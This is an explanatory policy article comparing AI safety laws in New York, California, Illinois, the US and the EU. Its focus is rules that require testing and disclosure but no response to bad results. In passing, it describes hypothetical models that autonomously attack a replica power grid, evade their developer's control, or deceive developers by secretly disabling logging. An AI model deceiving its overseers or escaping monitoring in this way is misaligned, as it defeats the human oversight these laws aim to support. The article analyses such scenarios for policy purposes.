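# AI rules that require testing and disclosure but no response to the results

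## What it means to require measurement without a response

A measurement-only rule is a law or regulation that requires a company to test a product, or to disclose how it tests, but does not require it to act on a bad result. Some of the first laws on artificial intelligence take this form, including New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which covers software that scores or classifies job applicants. Before an employer uses such software, an independent auditor must test whether it favours one sex, or some racial and ethnic groups, over others, and the employer must post a summary of the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), which answers employers' common questions, addresses whether an employer must stop using a tool if the audit results seem to show discrimination. It states that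 the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results".

### The five links of a safety rule

A rule that ran the whole way from a possible danger to its removal would have to settle five things, which form a chain:

1. Coverage: which companies and products fall under the rule.
2. Measurement: what those companies must test, and how.
3. Publication: what they must tell the public or the state.
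4. Response: what they must do about the result.
5. Checking: who makes sure that they do all this.

Local Law 144 settles four of these, some in fine detail. It covers employers and employment agencies that use a tool to screen applicants, or employees up for promotion, for jobs in the city. To be covered, the tool must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The law defines a job candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, so it does not cover an employer that uses software only to search a bank of résumés or to invite people to apply. The vendor that built the tool has no duty to have it audited.

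The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of every 100 men and 20 of every 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 20/50, or 0.4. The employer must publish the ratios, the number of applicants, the source of the data and the date of the audit, and must obtain a new audit every year.

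The statute, reproduced in an online archive of AI laws as AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021), sets no ratio at which a tool fails and requires no action after a low one. The employer in the example can post the 0.4 and keep screening applicants with the same tool. It can do the same a year later if another audit again finds a ratio of 0.4.

The law does provide for checking, but the city has done it poorly. The department's commissioner, Mayuga (2025), told city council members in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that her agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. The State Comptroller examined the agency's work in December 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a client note by the law firm DLA Piper.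 Poor enforcement is a separate problem from the missing response requirement and needs a separate fix. Even if perfect enforcement produced an audit for every tool the law covers, employers would still be free to do nothing about the findings.

California came close to enacting a rule with all five links. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's account of the bill's successor, describes SB 1047. The bill covered models that took about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm, let the public see the records in redacted form, and hire an outside auditor. The bill also prohibited the release of any model that posed an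 unreasonable risk. Lawyers could have disputed the meaning of "unreasonable", but a developer with alarming test results would at least have had to contend with the ban.

Laws that require developers to disclose what data they train on have a similar problem. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify three gaps. There is a specification gap when a law requires disclosures other than those needed for its stated goal, an enforcement gap when nobody ensures that companies disclose accurately, and an impact gap when the disclosed information doesn't change what developers do or what the public understands. Only the impact gap corresponds to the missing response, and only in part, because requiring companies to act would not by itself make the public better informed.

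### Terms used in frontier AI rules

Hiring software does one narrow job, but the newer rules cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and use their own terms.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. One kind, the uplift study, compares how well people perform a task with a model's help and without it, for example using only the internet. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation that runs it. They distinguish it from verification, which means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used.

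An audit is an examination against stated criteria by someone outside the organisation. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI companies would combine evaluation with verification and require access to information that the companies do not publish. They argue that disclosure alone is not enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. New York's "bias audit" only partly fits the definition of an audit. The auditor is independent and the city's rules fix the calculation, but the rules set no pass mark, so a tool cannot fail.

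Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by performance, counting a model if it is no more than a year behind the best. Legislators mostly use computing power instead. California's current law, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and reserves most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Computing power is a crude proxy for danger, but a company can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model whose abilities it could test.

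Most of these companies have a safety framework, a published plan for testing their models for severe risks and deciding what to do about them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A typical framework centres on a capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, at which the company promises stronger safeguards. One common worry is that a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon, and a framework might commit the company to hold back any model with that ability until certain protections are in place. The report calls such promises if-then commitments.

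The "then" is a response, so a company's voluntary plan may contain the link between results and response that the law leaves out, though not every plan does. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed 12 published policies in 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment of a model in nine and conditions for halting its development in eight. The paper also says that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification.

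When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran and the safeguards it applied. California's law requires a version of this, called a transparency report, and allows companies to publish a system card instead.

### Four duties that are easy to confuse

"Mandatory safety testing" can refer to at least four different duties, and a company can satisfy some of them while ignoring the others. Public argument about AI laws often treats them as one.

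Local Law 144 imposes a duty to test by naming a calculation that somebody must perform. SB 53 is looser. It requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, but *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that the law specifies no standards or methods for that framework. Before the final vote, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how they assess" these risks. A company must disclose its testing policy, but it chooses which tests the policy includes. Two companies could therefore comply with evaluations of very different difficulty, and a reader who knew only that both had complied would learn little about which model was safer.

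SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. The rule applies to the truthfulness of the report, so a developer that accurately reports an alarming result does not violate it. A developer that publishes a reassuring report it knows to be false does, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

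The own-framework duty is the legal duty to follow the safety plan that the company itself wrote. It is the duty most easily mistaken for a duty to act on results, and sometimes it works like one. If a framework promises that the company will not release a model above a given threshold without a given safeguard, doing so breaks the law. But the duty's force depends entirely on the wording of the promise. A commitment to "consider appropriate measures" is very hard for a prosecutor to enforce. The company may also rewrite the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

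The last kind of rule is a response duty, which legally requires a company to take a specified action, such as to fix, limit, delay or stop, when a test gives a specified result. The legislature sets the consequence, and the company cannot change it. SB 1047's ban on release was a loosely worded duty of this kind. SB 53 has no such duty. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, an essay critical of SB 53, points out that the law "does not prohibit deployment of models that fail whatever safety evaluations the developer chooses". That is true of the statute's own terms, but it leaves out the case in which the developer's framework contains the prohibition.

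A rule can impose heavy fines and still require only measurement. Under Local Law 144, a first violation costs up to $500 and each later one between $500 and $1,500, and every day of unlawful use counts as a new violation. An employer that screened applicants with an unaudited tool every day for a year could therefore owe as much as $546,500. It would owe nothing under that law if it commissioned the audit, posted the results, gave applicants the required notices and kept using the tool, even if the audit found an impact ratio of 0.4.

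California's penalties are larger but follow much the same pattern. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report a critical safety incident or departs from its own framework. Honestly reporting a bad result is not one of the listed violations.

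A different law may still attach consequences to the results. DCWP reminds employers that federal, state and city laws prohibit discrimination regardless of what Local Law 144 omits, and it refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights. In December 2025 New York State amended its human rights law to expressly recognise disparate impact claims, which allege that a practice harms a protected group, intentionally or not. In the law-firm note *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, Hall warns employers that bias audit figures could support such a claim.

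This pressure is real, but it works differently from a duty to respond because someone has to bring a case. The employer can then defend the tool by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and that no less discriminatory practice would serve. The 0.4 ratio is evidence in that dispute, but no particular ratio decides it. The pressure also isn't equally strong everywhere, since an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority.

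### Why legislators choose this design

The usual justification is that legislators must act before they know which response is right. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A rule that only gathers information seems to avoid both risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policies to use.

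This uncertainty is a fair reason to leave out a response duty, since a legislature can hardly require a remedy it cannot yet describe, but it explains California's other omissions less well. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments meant to address opponents' concerns removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Independent audits would have produced more evidence, and probably better evidence, so their removal looks more like a concession to get the bill passed than caution about what the evidence might show.

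## What the frontier AI laws require after a bad result

A hypothetical company has just trained a large new model and plans to release it in six weeks. Its safety staff run an uplift study in which two groups of people with modest technical skills try to break into a replica of an electricity company's computer network, one group with the model's help and the other with only the internet. Most of the people with the model succeed, and nobody in the other group does. The company exceeds both thresholds in California's SB 53, for computing power and revenue, so all of the law's duties apply to it.

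The laws differ considerably in what the company must do next. SB 53 may not cover this result at all.

### Whether help with hacking counts

Most of SB 53's duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

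An attack on a power grid could reach the scale the law requires. But in the study, people carried out the attack with the model's help, and the enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, counts assistance only for the four kinds of weapon. On a plain reading, a model that turns amateurs into capable hackers poses no catastrophic risk under the law as long as the amateurs stay in charge. The law does not define meaningful oversight, so the state could argue that someone who types one instruction and walks away is not exercising it. That argument would not help much with a study in which people worked alongside the model for hours.

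Earlier drafts of California's bill did not have this gap. In July 2025 its list of dangerous capabilities included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to an analysis that month by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The July text also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, so a model that helped hundreds of criminals steal a few million dollars each could have met that test. Under the enacted law, each theft is probably a separate incident and far too small to count. The enacted law did lower the casualty threshold, from more than 100 people to more than 50. New York and Illinois copied California's final definition almost word for word, so all three laws have the same gap.

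The rest of SB 53 clearly applies only if the result is worse. Suppose that in another test, the staff give the model a target and a one-line instruction and leave it alone overnight, and by morning it has shut down the replica grid. The company concludes that releasing the model would create a foreseeable and material risk of a real attack on the scale the law describes.

### The clauses of SB 53

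The company should already have a published framework when it runs the grid test. SB 53 requires the framework to describe the company's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies "based on the results of assessments", and its review of those results when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. So the framework has to explain how the company would use a result like this one in that decision, but it doesn't have to name a point at which the company would stop. A framework under which a group of executives reads the results and then decides would cover the required subject.

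The company must publish the transparency report before or at release. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps the company took under its framework. The company therefore has to disclose the grid test, but it may do so on release day, when customers already have the model. If it shelves the model, it does not have to publish a report. It may also redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, which could easily cover a description of how a model attacks a power grid. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law gives no official a specific right to see that text.

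A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less has a much lighter duty. Its report must include facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it can leave out the grid test.

Companies often use their models internally before release, and may do so during these six weeks. SB 53 separately requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use". The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office in writing. The grid test belongs in the summary if the company used it to assess what the model might do while working for its own staff, but not if it assessed only what customers might do with the model. On a three-month schedule, the company could test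 the model, use it and release it between summaries.

The internal-use summaries are confidential, and no provision requires the office to act on an alarming one. The office must review incident reports, and it may pass those and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but neither provision mentions the summaries.

A bad test result does not in itself count as an incident that the developer must report. The law requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident on the law's list require actual harm. They are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)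 that results in death or injury, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that only displays hacking skill does not trigger the duty to report, but if the model in the grid test had secretly switched off the logging, the company might have had 15 days to report it.

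The ban on misleading statements limits what the company can say when it releases the model. It could not knowingly make a false claim that testing had found no serious cyber risk, or that it had followed its framework.

The staff who ran the test have some protection if they object to the release. An employee responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents may go to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The final amendments removed this protection for contractors, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025, so an outside specialist hired to build the replica grid would not have it. Even after hearing from an employee, the attorney general would need to find a violation of the law before suing for a penalty.

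Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the penalties cover. They apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law but would not face these penalties. SB 53 also gives no agency or court the power to halt a model because it is dangerous.

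A company could therefore comply with all of these clauses by describing its process, disclosing a summary of the grid result and sending the state its confidential summaries, and still release the model on schedule. Whether it complied with the whole law would depend on what it had written in its framework.

### The duty to follow one's own framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to "comply with" its published framework, so a firm promise in that framework could change what the law requires after a bad result. A developer might promise, for example, not to release a model that can attack critical infrastructure without human supervision until outside testers have confirmed that its safeguards work. Releasing the model without that confirmation would be a violation. The attorney general would have to prove only that the developer had made the promise in its framework and broken it, not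 that the model was dangerous or that anyone was harmed.

SB 53 is therefore only partly a measurement-only rule, unlike New York City's Local Law 144, which is purely one. California can enforce a response to a bad result, but the company decides whether there will be one, what triggers it and how much it will cost.

The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. It must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It can weaken the framework as well as strengthen it, without approval from the state, and its justification doesn't have to meet any standard. It doesn't have to give notice of changes that are not material, and it initially decides which changes are material.

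Read literally, the 30-day deadline would let the company raise its cyber threshold on Monday, release the model on Tuesday, and publish the new threshold four weeks later. However, the law requires a company to comply with a framework that it has published, so an unpublished revision may not count yet. A transparency report that left readers to assume the old threshold still applied could also be misleading. The case against the literal reading looks stronger, but the text does not settle the matter. Even if the literal reading is wrong, the company could publish the new framework on Tuesday morning, before the release.

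The duty may not cover everything in a company's framework, either. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk. If the company had also promised to hold back models that help human hackers, as in the original uplift study, it could argue that this promise was outside the legal framework and that breaking it did not violate the law.

The duty also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. The state can hardly enforce a vague promise, so a company that commits to a clear stopping point takes on a legal risk that its vaguer competitors avoid. SB 53 counters this only by specifying which subjects a framework must cover. Breaches may also go unnoticed. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer is following its own framework. Without a whistleblower, the attorney general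 would mostly have to rely on what the company had published.

### How California's bill lost its response duties

The vetoed SB 1047 would have treated the grid test very differently. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training began, including the ability to shut the whole system down. After the test, the company would have had to make reasonable efforts to put safeguards in place, and it could not have released the model while the risk remained unreasonable. The attorney general could have seen unredacted records and asked a court for an injunction. If a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30 percent for later offences. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

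Governor Newsom's veto message did not reject the idea of a response duty. He wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous. He also said that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and did not rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. He then set up a working group led by three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. Its June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and third-party assessment.

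Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047, put many of these ideas into SB 53, a bill he had already introduced. Of all the versions of SB 53, the one dated 8 July 2025 came closest to requiring a response to bad results. If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to publish its reasons for releasing it anyway, how it had reached the decision, and the limitations of the assessments it had relied on. The company with the grid result could still have released its model, but its executives would have had to write an uncomfortable public explanation that others could easily quote later.

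At a hearing on 16 July, Wiener agreed to strengthen the bill further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the amendments in its analysis. Comparing that analysis with the enacted text shows what happened to the amendments and to some provisions already in the bill.

| In the bill or agreed in July 2025 | In the enacted law |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities in both the framework and the transparency report | The framework must describe them; the report must summarise assessments and results |
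| Disclosure of the safeguards applied at each threshold, and of how well they worked | A general summary of "other steps taken" under the framework |
| A report to the attorney general when a model first crosses certain thresholds | Dropped |
| Published reasons for releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk | Dropped |
| Disclosure of whether the developer can fully shut a model down | Dropped |
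| Yearly independent audits from 2030 | Dropped |
| Published assessments of risk from internal use | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |

Only part of the July text on thresholds and safeguards remains. A company must still state its thresholds and summarise the results of its assessments. If a model has crossed a threshold, the summary should usually reveal it. The requirement to send a separate notice to the attorney general is gone. That notice would not have required the company to act, but a law-enforcement official could have learned from it about the grid test while the model was still in the laboratory.

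One late change strengthened SB 53. The July text required a developer to write, implement and publish its safety protocol, and the enacted law adds "comply with". "Implement" may already have meant much the same, but the addition removes the doubt. Under the enacted law, only a developer's own promises can oblige it to hold back a dangerous model.

### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*. New York followed that blueprint by weakening a bill its legislature had already passed.

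That bill was the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the version passed in June 2025 "would bar model releases that pose certain risks". That version also included independent audits and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Under it, the grid test might well have blocked the release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 but negotiated changes with the legislature, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to a note by the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

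The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the original article and replaces it with a close copy of SB 53. This removes the ban on release and the audits. A company's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten subjects as in SB 53, and the company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These differences from SB 53 don't change what happens to a company that has a bad test result but no incident.

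Unlike California, New York created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The office may consider further reporting and publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency, so New York can demand more information without returning to the legislature. The office may also pass the confidential summaries of internal-use risk to other government bodies. However, the act mentions no power to order a company to respond to the information.

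The act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. But the statement must identify the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the act gives the office no ground for refusing it because of a test result. A company that operates without a current statement faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

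Illinois restored the audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Much of the act repeats California's text, including the requirement that developers comply with their own frameworks. From 2028, it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. No other US jurisdiction imposes such an audit, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), a commentary that treats the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set.

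In the grid case, the audit's effect would depend on the company's framework. If the company had promised to wait for outside testers and then released the model without them, the auditor, who can see unredacted documents, would have to describe any material deviation from the framework and recommend improvements. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general. It would not have to adopt the recommendations or withdraw the model. But the attorney general would then have an outsider's account of the broken promise, and the Illinois General Assembly set the penalty for breaking such a promise at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

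If the framework had promised only that executives would consider the results, and they had considered them, the auditor would find nothing wrong. The auditor compares a company's conduct with its paperwork and with the act's disclosure rules, so a company could get a clean report while selling a model that can shut down a power grid. Illinois has fixed how compliance is checked but left the rules on responding to results much as they are in California's law.

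### The 2023 executive order

The federal government had its own reporting rule for a little over a year. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president gather information from industry. Companies working on the largest models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and how the models had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system do harm. They also had to describe the measures they had taken to meet safety objectives.

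The order fitted the hacking case better than SB 53 does. Its definition of a risky model included one that could enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and it did not require the model to act without a human. The government therefore wanted to hear about results like those in the uplift study. But the public had no right to see what companies reported, and the reporting provision did not require a company to delay or change a model with alarming results. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

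### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only law in this comparison under which a regulator can restrict a model because of the risk it poses. It also covers models trained with less computing power than the American laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and lets the regulator consider other measures, such as the number of business users. A panel of scientists can also alert the regulator to a model below the EU threshold.

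The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and mitigate the systemic risks it poses in the EU. The duty to mitigate requires a response to the results, since a company that found a serious risk and only described it would be in breach. But the duty is loose, because the act does not specify how far a company must reduce a risk or any test result that rules out release.

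Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that fills in some of the detail, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can rely on the code to show that they are meeting their duties, and those that do not must show compliance in some other adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

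That chapter names cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The risk includes making attacks easier for people who could not otherwise carry them out, so the chapter covers both the original uplift study and the grid test. The company must set criteria in advance for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If the risk fails those criteria, the company must add safeguards and assess the risk again before proceeding. If necessary, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model.

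The company still writes the criteria, much as it writes its own framework in California, and a company with lenient criteria will seldom have to stop. Unlike in California, however, a public authority can disagree with the company. Signatories send their frameworks and a report on each model to the AI Office, a department of the Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on these models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If its evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can require the company to mitigate that risk. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

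The Commission may use these powers, but a bad result does not oblige it to. The powers are also clearest for models already on the European market, because the act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Lawyers can argue about how much of the six weeks before release the exemption covers. The EU relies on a regulator who sees the results and can intervene. The public may learn less than it would in California, which relies much more on publication, because the code calls for published summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

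### What is in force

As of December 2026, only one of the three state laws is in effect, California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The amended RAISE Act and Illinois's law both take effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says that only some of the Illinois duties start then, including the disclosure statement and whistleblower protection. The framework and audit duties start in 2028. A company that got the grid result today would be subject to California's law and, if it sells in Europe, the AI Act.

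The federal government could still displace the state laws. President Trump's December 2025 executive order promised a national framework, and the White House released one in March 2026. It outlines the "minimally burdensome" rules that the administration wants Congress to adopt in place of state regulation. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, reports that two earlier attempts to pass such a law had failed and that the administration objects to the RAISE Act and other state laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. In August 2026, the accounting firm KPMG (2026) still wrote that some state AI laws might be challenged or preempted.

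SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. The contract exception can take effect without a vote in Congress. It could matter for models like the one in the grid test, since military and intelligence agencies have an obvious interest in software that can attack a network unsupervised.

States are converging on one model despite federal opposition. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of an emerging consensus on requiring companies to implement and publish safety frameworks, citing bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three enacted laws. A federal law built on that consensus could easily leave the company to decide how to respond to a bad result, as the states have. The table shows how each law would treat the company with the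 grid result.

| Law and status | Test required | Publication | Response duty | Who can halt a model over its risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Risk assessment before release | Redacted records | Reasonable safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | A court, at the attorney general's request |
| SB 53, California (in force) | No set test; the company describes its own | Framework, and a summary of results at release | Only what the company's framework promises | Nobody under this law |
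| RAISE Act as amended, New York (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | Nobody under this law |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Illinois (in stages, 2027 and 2028) | As in California, plus a yearly audit of compliance | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in California; no duty to act on audit findings | Nobody under this law |
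| Executive Order 14110, US (revoked January 2025) | Reporting of red-team results | None; reports went to the government | None | Nobody under the reporting rule |
| AI Act and Code of Practice, EU (in force) | Evaluation, including adversarial testing | Limited summaries under the code | Mitigate systemic risk; signatories may not proceed while it is unacceptable | The European Commission |

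## How publication could change conduct without a duty to act

Under SB 53, the company with the grid result can publish a summary of it and release the model on schedule. It might still hold the model back, because some of the people who learn about the result from the summary can make the release expensive. California is counting on this kind of pressure. The working group that Governor Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047 wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that transparency and independent risk assessment are "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare". It also warned that competition can discourage openness.

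Without a duty to act, publishing a test result can change a company's conduct only if somebody reads the result, understands it and has some power over the company. The table lists the people who might meet these conditions.

| Who must read the result | What they must understand | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Whether the hazard affects them, and how other products compare | Switch products or demand better contract terms |
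| Investors | How the result could affect the company's profits | Sell shares, withhold new money, vote against directors |
| Injured people's lawyers, then judges and juries | Whether the company knew of the hazard, and whether it caused the injury | Sue; award damages or order a practice to stop |
| A regulator acting under another law | Whether the result is evidence that the company broke that law | Investigate, fine and sometimes restrict the product |
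| Rivals | What the result reveals about the product's faults and the company's progress | Advertise against it, complain to a regulator, speed up their own work |
| Staff | Whether the company is doing what it said it would | Object, resign, report the company |
| Managers | How serious the hazard is and what a fix would cost | Order the fix |

### How each group might respond

Customers have the strongest reason to react to test results when they would suffer the harm themselves, but with AI the harm often falls on other people. The customer for hiring software is the employer, which may see an impact ratio of 0.4 mainly as a legal risk. Applicants the tool rejects can't choose a different one. If someone used a model to attack the power grid, most of the people who lost power would not be customers of the model's developer.

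Even when customers react to published results, the product may not get safer. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (Craswell, 2013) distinguishes disclosures that help buyers choose among existing products from those that give sellers a reason to improve them. An audit summary could lead a few careful employers to avoid a biased tool without reducing sales enough to make fixing it worthwhile for the vendor.

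Investors care about profits. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a simple securities market in which good news about a company's future returns raises its share price and bad news lowers it. The grid result could be bad news because it might lead to lawsuits, or good news because it shows that the company has built a very capable model. Securities law may not make the company disclose much more detail, since it often requires disclosure only of "material" facts, roughly those that would matter to a reasonable investor. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), many decisions supposedly about materiality really involve weighing the costs of disclosing against the risk of liability.

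A published test result can help a plaintiff prove carelessness in court by showing that the company knew about a hazard before somebody got hurt. This help usually comes only after the injury, and the plaintiff must still connect the injury to the hazard.

Economists disagree about whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies more open. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes a 2017 analysis by Dye in which higher damages for hiding information lead to less disclosure. One reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product when the seller stays silent, which makes silence more profitable. The 2024 paper's own analysis finds that higher damages can instead push a company towards full disclosure sooner. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds that the risk of being sued for hiding bad news leads companies to disclose less good news. If silence already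 suggests that nothing is wrong, a company gains less by announcing that all is well.

A regulator can act sooner than a court if another law gives it the power. New York's Commission on Human Rights could use a bias audit in a discrimination case, and the European Commission could follow up on a California transparency report if the company sells the same model in Europe. The official who reads the result must have enough expertise to recognise a possible violation, and a law must cover it.

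Competitors have the expertise to test each other's products. Plambeck and Taylor (2015) show that they also have an incentive to do so and to report violations, so that a regulator will block the products from sale. That incentive depends on a standard that a product can fail and a regulator that can stop sales, but Local Law 144 and SB 53 provide neither.

A published warning may also lead a rival to speed up its own work. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has proof of a hazard and must decide whether to warn the public. In the model, dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a warning suggests that the laboratory is ahead, and a rival may bring forward its next training run to catch up. Advanced laboratories lose the most from this and stay silent more often. In an example with invented numbers, 18 percent of advanced laboratories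 with a dangerous finding publish a warning, compared with 28 percent of other laboratories with such a finding, and the rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings.

Those warnings still lower the risk of an accident slightly, because they let defenders patch their systems. But if an outside reward for warnings is large enough, more laboratories give them, the rival always speeds up, and the risk ends up higher than with no warnings. In this example, compulsory publication would also make the rival speed up every time, because advanced laboratories could no longer keep their findings private.

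Ding points to an episode in April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded its own programme giving trusted users access to cybersecurity models. The public record doesn't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Evidence from the medical device industry suggests that companies do react to bad news about their rivals. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that innovation fell by 17 percent in the affected markets after a US regulator released withheld reports, mainly because of what companies learned about competitors' products.

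Publication may also inform a company's own staff, most of whom never see the safety team's results. An engineer who learns of the grid test from the transparency report can ask why the release is going ahead. Engineers who are hard to replace have more influence than most customers, though SB 53's whistleblower protection would not cover most of these engineers.

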